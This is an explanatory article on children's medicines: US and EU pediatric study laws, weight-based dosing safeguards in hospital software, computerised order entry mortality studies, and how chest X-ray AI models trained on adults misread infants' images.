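Suppose k is 0.8, m is 0.7 and the studies cost $12 million. A company gains $548 million on a drug with yearly sales of $2 billion and loses $3.6 million on one with yearly sales of $30 million. It breaks even at yearly sales of about $43 million. The formula doesn't account for how many children need the drug or how badly they need it.

Actual returns varied about as widely. In 2007 Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated costs and earnings for nine drugs that had received the six extra months of exclusivity. Net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. The least profitable studies lost 68 cents for each dollar spent, and the most profitable earned about $74.

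Critics call the large gains a windfall, since patients and insurers pay for them through six more months of high prices. Defenders usually reply that companies rarely did these studies voluntarily before the offer existed, and that a company with a good-selling drug needs some profit to do them. This is a fair argument for a reward, but not for one this large. A payment tied to the cost of the studies could have bought the best-rewarded work for far less, though someone would have to audit the costs, and companies would have less reason to keep them down.

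### How the mandate works

PREA automatically requires a company to study a drug in children when it applies to sell one with a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing regimen or route of administration. The requirement covers drugs and biological products, but not medical devices or the AI software in them. The U.S. Code's *Research Into Pediatric Uses for Drugs and Biological Products* requires safety and effectiveness data for every relevant age group, along with enough information to support a dose and a suitable formulation for each. A company usually has to send the FDA a study plan within 60 days of the meeting that ends the middle phase of adult testing, before the largest adult trials.

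The required studies only have to cover the use that the company claims for adults. If the drug might also treat a different disease in children, the mandate doesn't cover that disease, and the FDA can only ask for studies of it through a written request.

The FDA waives the required studies for all children if the studies are impossible or highly impracticable, or if strong evidence suggests that the drug would be ineffective or unsafe at every age. It also waives them if the drug offers children no meaningful advantage over existing treatments and few children are likely to take it. The FDA grants a partial waiver if a single age group meets any of these tests, or if the company has made reasonable attempts to develop a suitable formulation for that group and failed. If the FDA grants a waiver because of evidence that the drug would be ineffective or unsafe, the label must include that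 information.

A deferral only postpones the study until after the drug goes on sale for adults. The FDA can grant one because the adult evidence is ready first, or because it wants more safety data before exposing children. Both reasons are sensible, since adults shouldn't have to wait years for a drug while a company recruits young children. But the company wants approval most, and the FDA has much less leverage after granting it.

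The 2017 provision changed when a cancer drug must be studied in children. Children rarely get the cancers that adults get, so the FDA often used to waive the requirement. For applications since August 2020, a new adult cancer drug needs a study in children if it acts on a molecular target that matters in a childhood cancer, even if the two cancers arise in different organs. Dionna Green, who directs the FDA's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, reported at the FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025) that companies had planned 73 studies in five years under this provision. The old rule could have required at most 14 of them. Planned studies can still run late or fail, so these figures don't yet show whether the law benefits patients.

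### The European version

The EU's Paediatric Regulation, in force since 2007, combines a requirement to study medicines in children with a reward for doing so. A company must agree a paediatric investigation plan with a committee of the European Medicines Agency, normally soon after the first adult trials. It cannot file a valid application for the adult use unless it has completed the plan or obtained a waiver or deferral. A company that completes the plan can get six more months on its supplementary protection certificate, which extends patent protection for medicines. In the United States, a required study does not qualify for the reward by itself, but the FDA can make it eligible by including it in a written request.

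| | US incentive (BPCA) | US mandate (PREA) | EU Paediatric Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a study | The FDA asks and the company may refuse | The company must, when it files certain applications | The company must, when it files certain applications |
| Uses covered | Any use that might benefit children | The use claimed for adults, or the molecular target for cancer drugs | Conditions linked to the adult use |
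| Reward | Six months of exclusivity | None by itself | Six months of extra protection |
| Drugs for rare diseases | Eligible | Mostly exempt | Covered, with two more years of exclusivity as the reward |

The EU also allows deferrals and has similar problems with them. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* (2018) found that many required studies remained unfinished, and that companies were significantly less likely to complete those postponed until after authorisation. This may be partly because trials in infants are more likely to be postponed than trials in teenagers, and are also harder to finish. In 2023 the European Commission proposed basing more of the requirements on how a drug works, as the American cancer provision does.

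### What the studies changed

Anjali Deshmukh, speaking for the American Academy of Pediatrics at the FDA meeting, put the total at more than 1,335 label changes under the two American laws. That total is larger than the number of medicines involved because a product can count once when regulators review studies in older children and again years later for younger ones, according to the FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes*. The FDA reported that 51 drugs and 25 biological products gained label information about children in 2024 alone.

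Most of the changes came from the mandate. Green went further and said that the power to require studies drives drug development for children much more than the incentive does. The incentive's task is harder in one respect, because it can apply to uses that the mandate can't cover.

The yearly counts in FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021* give some idea of what the requested studies found. They show 77 label changes attributed to BPCA from 2007 to 2021. The rows below add up to more than 77 because a change can fall into more than one category.

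| Content of the label change | Number | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and effectiveness not established in children | 39 | 51% |
| Approved ages extended to more children | 32 | 42% |
| New or stronger safety information | 20 | 26% |
| Boxed warning (the most prominent kind) with information about children | 4 | 5% |
| Specific change to a children's dose | 1 | 1% |

About half of the changes therefore left the label with much the same message that Shirkey complained about, but the message was now based on a study. A doctor who learns that a drug failed in a trial with children can look for another one, whereas the old disclaimer meant only that no company had tested the drug in children. The single dose change in the table understates how often adult doses were wrong, because a label that extends a drug to six-year-olds will normally include a dose for them, and the table counts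 that change under ages.

Compulsory studies seem to lead to favourable label changes more often. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of 64 whose labels changed after a required study, 45 gained a first approval for children, 12 gained a wider age range and only 7 gained a statement that the drug lacked safety or benefit. One likely reason is that required studies test uses that have already succeeded in adults. Another is that unfavourable findings took 8.3 years on average to reach the label, compared with 5.7 years for a new approval, so a count that stops in 2024 will have missed more of the failures.

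### Late studies and the 2026 penalties

McGonigle and colleagues found that about a third of the 552 drugs approved in those years came with a study requirement. By the end of 2024, 222 of the required studies had passed their original deadlines. Companies had finished 122 of these (55%), including 54 (24.3% of the 222) on time. Ten years after approval, an estimated 52.8% of the drugs had at least some information from required studies on their labels. Under the original deadlines, about 90% of the drugs should have had all their studies finished by then.

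Some of the delay occurs because studies in children are hard to carry out. Few children have a given disease, and several companies may be trying to recruit the same ones. Deferral makes recruitment harder, because parents have little reason to enter a child in a randomised trial if a doctor can already prescribe the drug. Zito and colleagues cite the ethicist Norman Fost's observation that families can mistake familiar off-label treatments for standard ones and prefer them to a trial, even when nobody has properly evaluated them. McGonigle and colleagues also found that completion varied by type of study. Companies had completed 71% of the studies due by the end of 2024 that mainly measured how the body handles a drug or responds to it, but only 47% of those that mainly tested whether the drug worked.

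It is harder to say how much of the delay was avoidable. The FDA grants about 70% of requests for more time, and the public explanations are vague. In 2015 it approved rolapitant, a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy, and required two studies in children. It modified the requirements in 2019 and dropped them in 2020 without publishing a reason. GAO's *Pediatric Research* reported in 2011 that the FDA could count about 130 products that companies had studied, but did not know whether there were more. In 2025 Deshmukh complained that outsiders could still hardly follow the status of a required study.

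For most of PREA's history, the FDA's main response to a missed deadline was a public letter. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, looked at 137 studies required for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Sixty-five ran late, and the FDA sent letters about nine of those. Companies later completed two of the nine, and the other seven were still late after a median of 4.1 years. Deshmukh's team found that nine companies had never answered their letters. The FDA could fine companies over late studies in adults, but PREA barred it from doing so over late studies in children.

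Congress removed the bar on penalties on 3 February 2026. *A Closer Look at FDA Policies Included in the Consolidated Appropriations Act*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, describes the new procedure. Before seeking penalties, the FDA must send the company a letter, give it 45 days to reply, and conclude that the company failed to pursue the study with due diligence. The agency still cannot withdraw a drug's approval over a missing study. The U.S. Code listed no later amendment as of 11 November 2026.

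An earlier House version, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1262* (2025), would have limited penalties to failures at least 180 days after enactment. If the final law kept that clause, the first punishable failures date from August 2026, which is too recent to show whether fines will speed up studies. The final law also extended the cancer provision to certain drug combinations, but only for applications from February 2029.

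### Newborns, rare diseases and old drugs

Newborns are still the least studied age group. Among the 338 required studies that McGonigle and colleagues examined, 18.3% enrolled babies under one month old, while 79.3% enrolled adolescents. They found no clear difference between age groups in how often companies completed the studies, so the shortage seems to begin when regulators and companies decide which ages to include. Part of the shortage is justified, because newborns don't get conditions such as migraine or type 2 diabetes. But Green acknowledged at the FDA meeting that newborns receive most of their medicines off-label and that very few new treatments are in development for diseases particular to them. The FDA has responded with guidance, workshops and a neonatology team that advises its reviewers.

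PREA leaves a larger gap by exempting drugs for rare diseases, which American law calls orphan drugs, unless they fall under the cancer provision. Deshmukh said these drugs made up 52% of the new drugs approved in 2024, and that between half and three quarters of rare diseases occur in children. Companies often study children anyway, because children are the patients, but they may leave out the youngest. Deshmukh cited an FDA finding that up to 36% of drugs for rare diseases affecting children are approved without comprehensive information about children. Supporters of the exemption argue that trials in tiny populations are hard, and that requiring them might discourage companies from developing the drugs. Deshmukh replied that the FDA can already waive studies that aren't feasible, and that it could narrow the exemption by regulation, without Congress.

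Off-patent drugs fall outside both schemes. Six more months of exclusivity are worthless to a company with none left, and the mandate mostly applies to new applications. BPCA therefore has the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, pay for studies of older drugs. Aaron Pawlyk, speaking for the institute that runs the programme, counted 26 label updates so far and 11 more on the way.

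The programme's budget has stayed at $25 million a year since 2002, and inflation in research costs had halved its value by 2022. It has paid only for early-phase studies of dosing and safety, so it has had no money to test whether an old drug works in children when adult results can't answer that. In the 2025 fiscal year the NIH also cut the cap on the programme's contracts from $18 million to $11 million. The $507.9 million that one company gained from its six months of exclusivity would fund the programme at $25 million a year for twenty years.

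### When adult evidence will do

Fully testing every drug in every age group would expose many children to trials from which doctors would learn little. PREA therefore lets the FDA infer effectiveness from adult trials if the disease and the drug's effects are "sufficiently similar" in adults and children, usually with added data, such as drug levels in children's blood. The agency can also apply results from one age group of children to another. Its reviewers must document the science behind either inference.

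ICH E11A, a guideline that American, European, Japanese and other regulators agreed in 2024, sets out how to make that judgement. These regulators and the drug industry use ICH to harmonise their technical rules. Green called E11A the first international guideline on the topic, and Kudgus Lokken and colleagues count it among the frameworks that increasingly support using models to choose children's doses.

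Under E11A, a company names a reference population, such as adults, and a target population, such as children aged six to eleven. It compares them on the course of the disease, how the drug behaves in the body, and the response to treatment, then designs studies to resolve what remains uncertain. The guideline treats similarity as a matter of degree. The company may only need to find the dose that gives children the same drug levels as adults if the evidence for similarity is strong, but may need a full trial in children if it is weak.

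Between these extremes, a company can run a small trial in children and combine it statistically with the adult results. In a simple version, a is the benefit measured in adults, c is the benefit measured in children, and s_a and s_c are the standard errors, which are larger for less precise results. The weight w runs from 0, which ignores the adults, to 1, which counts them in full:

estimate = (w × a/s_a² + c/s_c²) / (w/s_a² + 1/s_c²)

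Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 8 points in adults, with a standard error of 1, and by 2 points in a small trial of children, with a standard error of 3. Giving the adult data full weight (w = 1) produces an estimated benefit for children of 7.4 points. A weight of 0.1 gives 4.8, and a weight of 0 gives 2. The estimate here depends more on w, which is a judgement about similarity, than on the children's trial result. When w is high, the large adult trials outweigh that result, just as ninety adults outweigh ten children in an average dose. E11A expects companies to justify borrowing from adult data before they see the results, so a reviewer can at least challenge the assumption.

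A drug's safety in children is harder to infer from adult data than its effectiveness. E11A allows some use of adult safety data, but children can have vulnerabilities that adults have outgrown. Tetracycline, an antibiotic introduced in 1955, binds calcium and damages the enamel of developing teeth. Adults' teeth have finished forming, so no adult trial could have revealed the problem. Zito and colleagues report that eight years passed before a definitive paper established the cause, and by then several million children had taken the drug.

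## Weight-based dosing rules and prescribing software

A tested children's dose only helps if someone applies it correctly. Most children's doses are in milligrams per kilogram, so a doctor who doesn't know the child's weight has to guess it or fall back on an adult dose. Hospitals have tried to prevent this by requiring staff to weigh every patient, record the weight in kilograms only, and include it in every child's medication order. Software then checks the weight against the child's age and the dose against set limits, and can block an order until someone enters a weight.

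### Who requires a weight in kilograms

In the United States these rules are mostly voluntary. *Weighing All Patients in Kilograms* (Stone, 2026), a position statement for the Emergency Nurses Association, names the lack of a national mandate as a main obstacle. It cites a 2018 survey in which fewer than 60% of hospitals recorded adults' weights in kilograms only.

In 2008 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, advised them to weigh all children in kilograms. It also wanted prescribers to write out how they calculated each dose and a pharmacist or nurse to check the calculation, according to *New recommendations for pediatric medication safety*. But the Joint Commission's *Preventing pediatric medication errors* said only that accredited hospitals "should consider" these steps. In 2017 the Commission proposed requiring hospitals to weigh children in kilograms,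 according to ECRI's *Joint Commission Seeking Comments on Proposals Related to Maternal Status Documentation* (2017). A draft of the Emergency Nurses Association's *Weighing All Patients in Kilograms* (2025) said the Commission "stopped short" of a requirement, but the final version omits that remark.

The Commission does require hospitals to make patients' weights available to the staff who manage their medicines, and to state in writing when children need weight-based doses. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, adds that the federal conditions for treating Medicare and Medicaid patients are similar. A hospital could apparently meet these requirements and still weigh children in pounds.

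The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit, goes further but has no power to enforce its advice. Its *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024) recommends that staff weigh each patient as soon as possible after admission instead of relying on an old or estimated weight. It also recommends that hospitals lock their scales so that nobody can weigh in pounds.

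Federal standards for how the software handles children are also voluntary. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required the federal health IT office to recommend certification criteria for products used in children's care. The 2020 recommendations included calculating doses by weight and checking them against limits for age and weight, but the office did not create a separate mandatory certification for children's software.

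In 2025 ISMP reported that its consultants often found hospitals whose software let staff order drugs without entering a weight. Some systems also let staff choose between pounds and kilograms. *Actual Weight in Kilograms*, an internal review by the American hospital group Providence, found that only three of the group's emergency departments weighed children properly in kilograms more than 85% of the time. In some departments the figure was as low as 39%.

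### What the checks catch and miss

A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so entering pounds as kilograms multiplies the dose by 2.2. A 10 kg toddler weighs 22 pounds. If a nurse types 22 into a box meant for kilograms, an order for paracetamol at 15 mg/kg comes to 330 mg instead of 150 mg. Stone cites two Pennsylvania analyses that attributed about a quarter of wrong-dose errors to confusion between the two units.

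A limit on milligrams per kilogram cannot detect this error, because 330 mg divided by the incorrect weight of 22 kg is 15 mg/kg. The software must also check the weight against another fact about the child, most obviously age. The State of Oregon's *Pediatric Weights Case Based Presentation* (2021) describes a record that accepts only kilograms and makes staff acknowledge any weight outside the expected range for the child's age.

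How well an age check works depends on how wide that range is. Let M be the median weight for the child's age, and suppose the software gives an alert above k × M. The slip turns a true weight W into 2.2 × W, so the alert appears only when

W > (k / 2.2) × M

If k is 1.5, the check catches the slip in any child above 68% of the median weight, which includes nearly all children. Teenagers' weights vary more, so a hospital that wants fewer false alarms might set k at 2.5 for them. The check would then miss the slip in every teenager below 114% of the median, which is more than half of them. Stone notes that many systems give no alert when a weight in pounds would also be plausible in kilograms. An age check also fails when the patient's date of birth is unknown, as with an unidentified child after an accident.

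Large teenagers need another safeguard even when their recorded weight is right. At 15 mg/kg, an 80 kg teenager would get 1,200 mg of paracetamol, above the usual adult dose of 1,000 mg. The Therapeutic Research Center, in *Keeping Pediatric Patients Safe*, advises capping most children's doses at the adult dose. With W in kilograms, the rule for paracetamol becomes

dose in mg = the smaller of 15 × W and 1,000

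The cap takes effect at about 67 kg. It partly corrects for the fact that clearance rises more slowly than weight.

The Center also warns about confusing a daily dose with a single dose. Paracetamol at 15 mg/kg four times a day is 60 mg/kg a day, and somebody who gives the daily amount at once gives four times the intended dose. The table compares how the three checks handle these errors.

| Error | Dose without checks | Weight-for-age alert | Limit per kilogram | 1,000 mg cap |
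|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse enters a 10 kg toddler's weight as 22 kg | 330 mg instead of 150 mg | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Nurse enters a 40 kg teenager's weight as 88 kg | 1,320 mg instead of 600 mg | May miss it | Misses it | Reduces the dose to 1,000 mg |
| Doctor orders a 10 kg toddler's daily total as one dose | 600 mg instead of 150 mg | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Doctor applies 15 mg/kg to an 80 kg teenager | 1,200 mg instead of 1,000 mg | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

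No single check catches all four errors, and the cap does not protect the small children in the table. All three checks also depend on correct limits. The nurseries that gave chloramphenicol to premature babies calculated the dose from each baby's weight, and software with limits taken from older children would have approved those doses.

In an emergency, staff may have no time to weigh a child. ISMP exempts cases where the delay could cause serious harm, and Stone recommends a tape that estimates weight from the child's length. Oregon's materials give a rough formula for babies under one year, which adds 9 to the age in months and halves the result, giving 7.5 kg for a six-month-old.

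### How often children get the wrong dose

Medication errors are still common in children's wards. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, a 2026 review by Chen, Meng and colleagues, combined 61 studies from 29 countries and regions. The researchers found errors in 28% of prescriptions and 32% of administered doses, and 54% of children experienced at least one error during the period studied. These percentages have different denominators, so the higher rate for administered doses does not mean that nurses make more mistakes than doctors.

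The rates cover all kinds of medication error, and many of the errors cause no harm. The rates also depend heavily on how researchers look for errors. Chen and colleagues excluded studies based only on voluntary reports, which miss many errors. The Therapeutic Research Center gives a much lower figure. It reports that just over 5% of children in hospital may experience an error, though it also estimates that errors are three times as likely in children as in adults.

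Prescribing error rates show no clear sign of improvement. The rate was 32% in the studies from 2013 to 2025, slightly above the overall average. This doesn't show that newer software has made prescribing worse, because the later studies covered different hospitals and may have used more thorough methods to find errors. Stone also cites research at two Australian children's hospitals that found the highest error rates among adolescents. Weight-for-age alerts are weakest in that group, although errors can have many other causes.

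### Three studies of computerised order entry

Hospitals usually run dose checks inside a computerised order entry system, where doctors type orders for drugs and tests. Three American children's hospitals that bought their systems from the same company, Cerner, compared death rates before and after introducing them and got three different results.

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced its system hospital-wide over six days in 2002. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) is a retrospective study of 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals. Before the change, 39 of 1,394 died. Afterwards, 36 of 548 died, compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system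 (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) covered 2,533 admissions to a children's intensive care unit in Seattle. Mortality fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Among children transferred from elsewhere, the group most like Pittsburgh's, mortality fell from 9.6% (12 deaths among 125 children) to 6.29% (10 among 159). These numbers are too small to rule out a modest harm, but they are hard to reconcile with a tripling of the odds.

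In the Stanford study, published in 2010, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues compared deaths with the number expected from a database of 42 similar hospitals and found a 20% fall, or about 36 fewer deaths over 18 months (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality*, 2010). The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Longhurst stressed that the result was a correlation. The hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing and introduced rapid response teams during those years.

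| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Children transferred from other hospitals | All intensive care admissions | Nearly 100,000 discharges across the hospital |
| Time before and after | 13 and 5 months | 13 and 13 months | Nearly 7 years and 18 months |
| Mortality before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Mortality after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |
| Authors' finding | Higher mortality | No significant change | Lower mortality |

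None of the three hospitals assigned patients to the old or new system at random, so anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) gives study dates which imply that Pittsburgh's five months with the system ran from November to March. Winter infections could therefore explain some of the rise in mortality, although adjusting for how ill the children were should have removed part of that effect.

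### How far adult-oriented design was to blame

Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, partly blamed the system's design. In an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), he said it was made for general medical and surgical wards, not for children. Ordering for a child entering intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, while a handwritten order took seconds. The doctor could not add another order while a pharmacist was working on one, even if the child was getting worse.

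But much of the delay came from other decisions. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists changes the hospital made alongside the software. Doctors could no longer send orders before a child had arrived and registered. The hospital moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, and doctors worked further from nurses while entering orders. These changes would have slowed treatment for a critically ill adult too.

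Seattle switched after Pittsburgh, and leaders from the two hospitals first worked together on Pittsburgh's problems, according to a summary of the study by Del Beccaro and colleagues. Seattle prepared standard sets of orders to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Longhurst explained in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that Stanford also adapted the software extensively. He said that Pittsburgh's extra deaths all came in the first three months after the switch. Pittsburgh's staff later reversed the increase, according to Healthcare Innovation.

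The Seattle result makes it unlikely that the software alone caused the deaths in Pittsburgh, but the original design may still have contributed, because Seattle had to work around it. The more damaging assumption was probably that patients could wait a few minutes for a drug, as the ward patients in the reference population could. Many of the transferred children could not. No study separated the effect of the screens from that of the pharmacy or the registration rule. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, call the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because the study designs and the hospitals' methods differed so much.

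The usual measure of success also hid the problem, as it had with sulfisoxazole at Babies Hospital. Carr and First report that harmful drug events in Pittsburgh fell significantly with the new system. Han and colleagues therefore urged hospitals to track deaths as well as medication errors.

### Adult normal ranges in children's records

Health records also flag test results and vital signs that fall outside a normal range. The Therapeutic Research Center advises pharmacists and prescribers to check whether their software uses adult ranges for every patient. Children normally have a faster pulse, faster breathing and lower blood pressure than adults. A typical adult range for a resting pulse is 60 to 100 beats a minute. Software that used this range for a baby would flag a healthy pulse of 130 as high, but would not flag a pulse of 70, which is dangerously slow for a newborn.

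Kidney tests can mislead in the same way. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly, and children normally have less of it than adults because they have less muscle. The Center recommends a children's formula for kidney function, such as the bedside Schwartz equation:

filtration rate = 0.413 × height in cm / creatinine in mg per decilitre

For a two-year-old who is 85 cm tall, a creatinine of 0.3 gives a filtration rate of 117, which is healthy. A creatinine of 0.9 gives a rate of 39, which is two thirds lower. But 0.9 is well within the adult range of about 0.6 to 1.2, so a doctor who relied on that range could miss the kidney damage and prescribe a full dose of a drug that the child now clears too slowly.

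This is a failure to select the right values, since normal values for children exist and the record usually contains the date of birth needed to choose them. The Center advises asking whether someone can adjust the ranges, so a hospital first has to notice that its screens show adult ranges.

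## Chest X-ray models trained on adults

Training an AI model to read X-rays fits millions of numbers inside the model to example images. If nearly all the examples come from adults, those numbers encode an adult standard. A hospital can change the adult normal ranges shown on its screens, but nobody can look up or edit the standard inside the model.

Many researchers take their examples from public collections of scans. *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets*, published by Stanley Hua, Lauren Erdman and colleagues in the journal Nature Health in April 2026, counts the children in those collections. The team also trained four models on adults' chest X-rays to spot enlarged hearts, then ran them on X-rays of healthy children. The models raised false alarms most often for babies.

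### Children's share of public scans

The team reviewed 203 public datasets, of which 135 had usable age information. Children made up 6,026 of the 512,608 patients in those 135, or about 1.2%, according to *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Only five datasets were explicitly for children.

In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, an earlier version of the study, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) counted anyone aged 17 or under as a child. They counted exactly where a dataset listed each patient's age. Otherwise they used age bands or, failing that, summary figures in the accompanying paper, and as a last resort any statement that all the patients were adults. They included only data that anyone can download without the owner's approval. This probably lowered the children's share, because owners often restrict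 access to children's scans, and the rule excluded most of the childhood cancer datasets in one large archive. The count therefore covers the data a developer can easily get, which is less than hospitals hold.

Children make up about 22% of the American population (*Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, Cincinnati Children's, 2026), but they need fewer scans than adults, so their share of imaging examinations is a fairer comparison. That share was about 4% across seven American health systems in 2016, more than three times children's share of the public datasets. The inclusion of cancer patients, who are mostly adults, explains little of the gap. When Erdman and colleagues left out datasets containing cancer patients, children's share in the earlier count rose only from just under 1% to 1.1%.

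The shortage of children's images varies by type of scan. For every child's image, Cincinnati Children's reports about 6 adult images in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT. Part of this variation has a good medical reason, since CT exposes patients to radiation and doctors prefer to examine children with ultrasound. But the ultrasound figure may understate the shortage, because in the 2025 version every child's ultrasound image came from one dataset of heart scans, which would be little help to somebody building a tool for children's kidneys.

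### Datasets without ages

A third of the 203 datasets give no ages. In a poster about the study, *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, Hua, Heller and colleagues note that this rules out any analysis by age. A researcher who suspects that a model fails on infants cannot pick out the infants to check or give them more weight in training.

In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a blog post on the 2025 version, Lu, Hua and Erdman suggest that some dataset owners consider age unimportant and that others fear it could help identify patients. The second concern is reasonable, but broad age bands would reduce the risk and still allow a basic check.

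Ages also disappear when researchers combine datasets. The team found 16 datasets that reused images from other public collections. Eight drew on sources that listed ages, and all eight dropped the ages. This matters more as developers build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that need data from many sources. Developers trained one such model, MedSAM, on 26 public datasets to outline structures in medical images. Erdman and colleagues estimate that these datasets included 14 children among 8,508 patients.

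*Prevention is better than cure* (2023) examines a public set of chest X-rays in which 68% of the images had no age, and some of the recorded ages were zero or far above 100. The training images included 107 of children, which the paper recommends deleting as noise because "children are not small adults". Paediatricians normally use that slogan to demand separate evidence for children. Deleting the images makes sense for a model that will be used only on adults, but the model then needs a label saying so.

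### Infant hearts and the adult limit

Doctors judge the size of a heart on an X-ray by comparing it with the chest. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the usual measure:

cardiothoracic ratio = greatest width of the heart / greatest width of the chest inside the ribs

An infant's heart fills more of the chest than an adult's. The normal ratio of heart width to chest width is below 50% in adults but below 60% in newborns (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022, *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*). A newborn with a heart 5.5 cm wide in a chest 10 cm wide has a ratio of 55%, which is normal for a newborn but would indicate an enlarged heart under the adult limit.

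Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* that software designed for adults can also mistake the thymus for an enlarged heart. The thymus, an immune gland behind the breastbone, is large in infancy and later shrinks. On an X-ray, its shadow can merge with the heart's and make the heart look wider.

Shin and colleagues show both kinds of error in Lunit INSIGHT, a commercial program for reading adult chest X-rays. It flagged an enlarged heart in a three-month-old boy whose cardiothoracic ratio was a normal 50%. In a four-month-old girl, it marked a healthy thymus as a nodule and as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material, as in pneumonia).

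The models in the Nature Health study learned to match images with labels such as "cardiomegaly", the medical term for an enlarged heart, rather than calculating the ratio. Most of the labeled patients were adults, so a heart that filled well over half of the chest was usually enlarged. The models misgeneralize when they apply that pattern to babies.

### Four adult-trained models and healthy children

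The team trained the same type of neural network separately on four datasets, one from Vietnam, one from Spain and two from the United States. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the ages in three of them, after restricting each to one type of view. Patients aged 40 to 65 dominate the two American datasets, and most patients in the Spanish one are over 65. The Spanish dataset and one of the American ones include some children but almost no infants.

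Each model gives an image a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. The team chose the cut-off that maximised Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model flags, and specificity is the share of normal hearts that it does not flag. The team set the cut-offs on images from the adult datasets, so the cut-offs also had a mostly adult reference population.

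The test images came from a dataset of children aged 0 to 10 at a major children's hospital in Vietnam. The team used only the images of healthy children, so every positive result was a false positive. *PediCXR* (2022), which introduced the dataset, says that few such public datasets exist for children.

False alarms were most common in children under two and fell steadily with age, whichever dataset the model was trained on. Lu and colleagues reported an error rate as high as 50% in the youngest group, aged 0 to 1. In the 2025 version, the correlation between age in years and the false alarm rate was −0.928, where −1 is a perfect straight-line fall. The researchers first rescaled the rates for each model, so the correlation shows how regularly they fell with age, not how steeply. Healthy adults showed no consistent pattern by age.

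A test on healthy children cannot show how many enlarged hearts the models would miss. But false alarms also cause problems, because a baby with a normal heart may need a further scan to rule out disease, and the parents have to wait for the result.

### How overall scores hid the errors

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same shortage of infants. If one patient in every thousand is an infant and the model gets half of the infants wrong, those mistakes lower its overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

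Averages can mislead even when all the patients are children. Shin and colleagues ran the Lunit program on 2,273 chest X-rays of patients up to 18 years old, and a children's radiologist supplied the correct answers. The program was 93.9% accurate at detecting enlarged hearts. But only 20 images showed one, and the published percentages imply that the program flagged 154 images, 136 of them wrongly. Its high accuracy came mostly from the many children with normal hearts whom it correctly did not flag.

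Shin and colleagues then excluded enlarged hearts, because the criteria for them differ by age, and measured accuracy on the other findings. Accuracy was 89.5% across all ages. When they also excluded children aged two or under, it rose to 96.9%, close to the manufacturer's 97–99% for adults. Children aged two or under accounted for 759 of the images and 81.5% of the 238 errors. The program was therefore wrong on about a quarter of their images, compared with about 3% of older children's images, so its problems with infants extend beyond the heart. The researchers could break down the results by age only because the hospital knew every patient's age.

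A model's score on adults does not reliably predict its score on children. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) trained eight models on the Vietnamese adult dataset and tested them on the Vietnamese children's dataset. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random image with a disease higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives 50%. Every model did at least 10 percentage points worse on children than on adults. The best result on children was 80%, from a model that scored 92% on adults.

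Models that scored well on adults generally did better on children too, but there were large exceptions. CLIP and BioViL-T scored 82% and 81% on adults under different training methods. On children, CLIP scored 69% and BioViL-T scored 39%, which is worse than guessing. The adult results alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer either model.

### Age or equipment

Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of age from other differences between their two datasets, such as how hospitals took the images. Some of the drop from 92% to 80% may come from the change of hospital and equipment. They also had few examples of some childhood diseases, which makes their averages less reliable.

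The comparison between adults and children in the enlarged-heart experiment has the same weakness. However, the experiment's main result is a trend among the children, who all came from one hospital. A difference between that hospital and the adult ones could raise the false alarm rate for all children, but would not by itself raise it more for babies than for nine-year-olds. The trend also appeared in all four models, including the one trained on Vietnamese adults.

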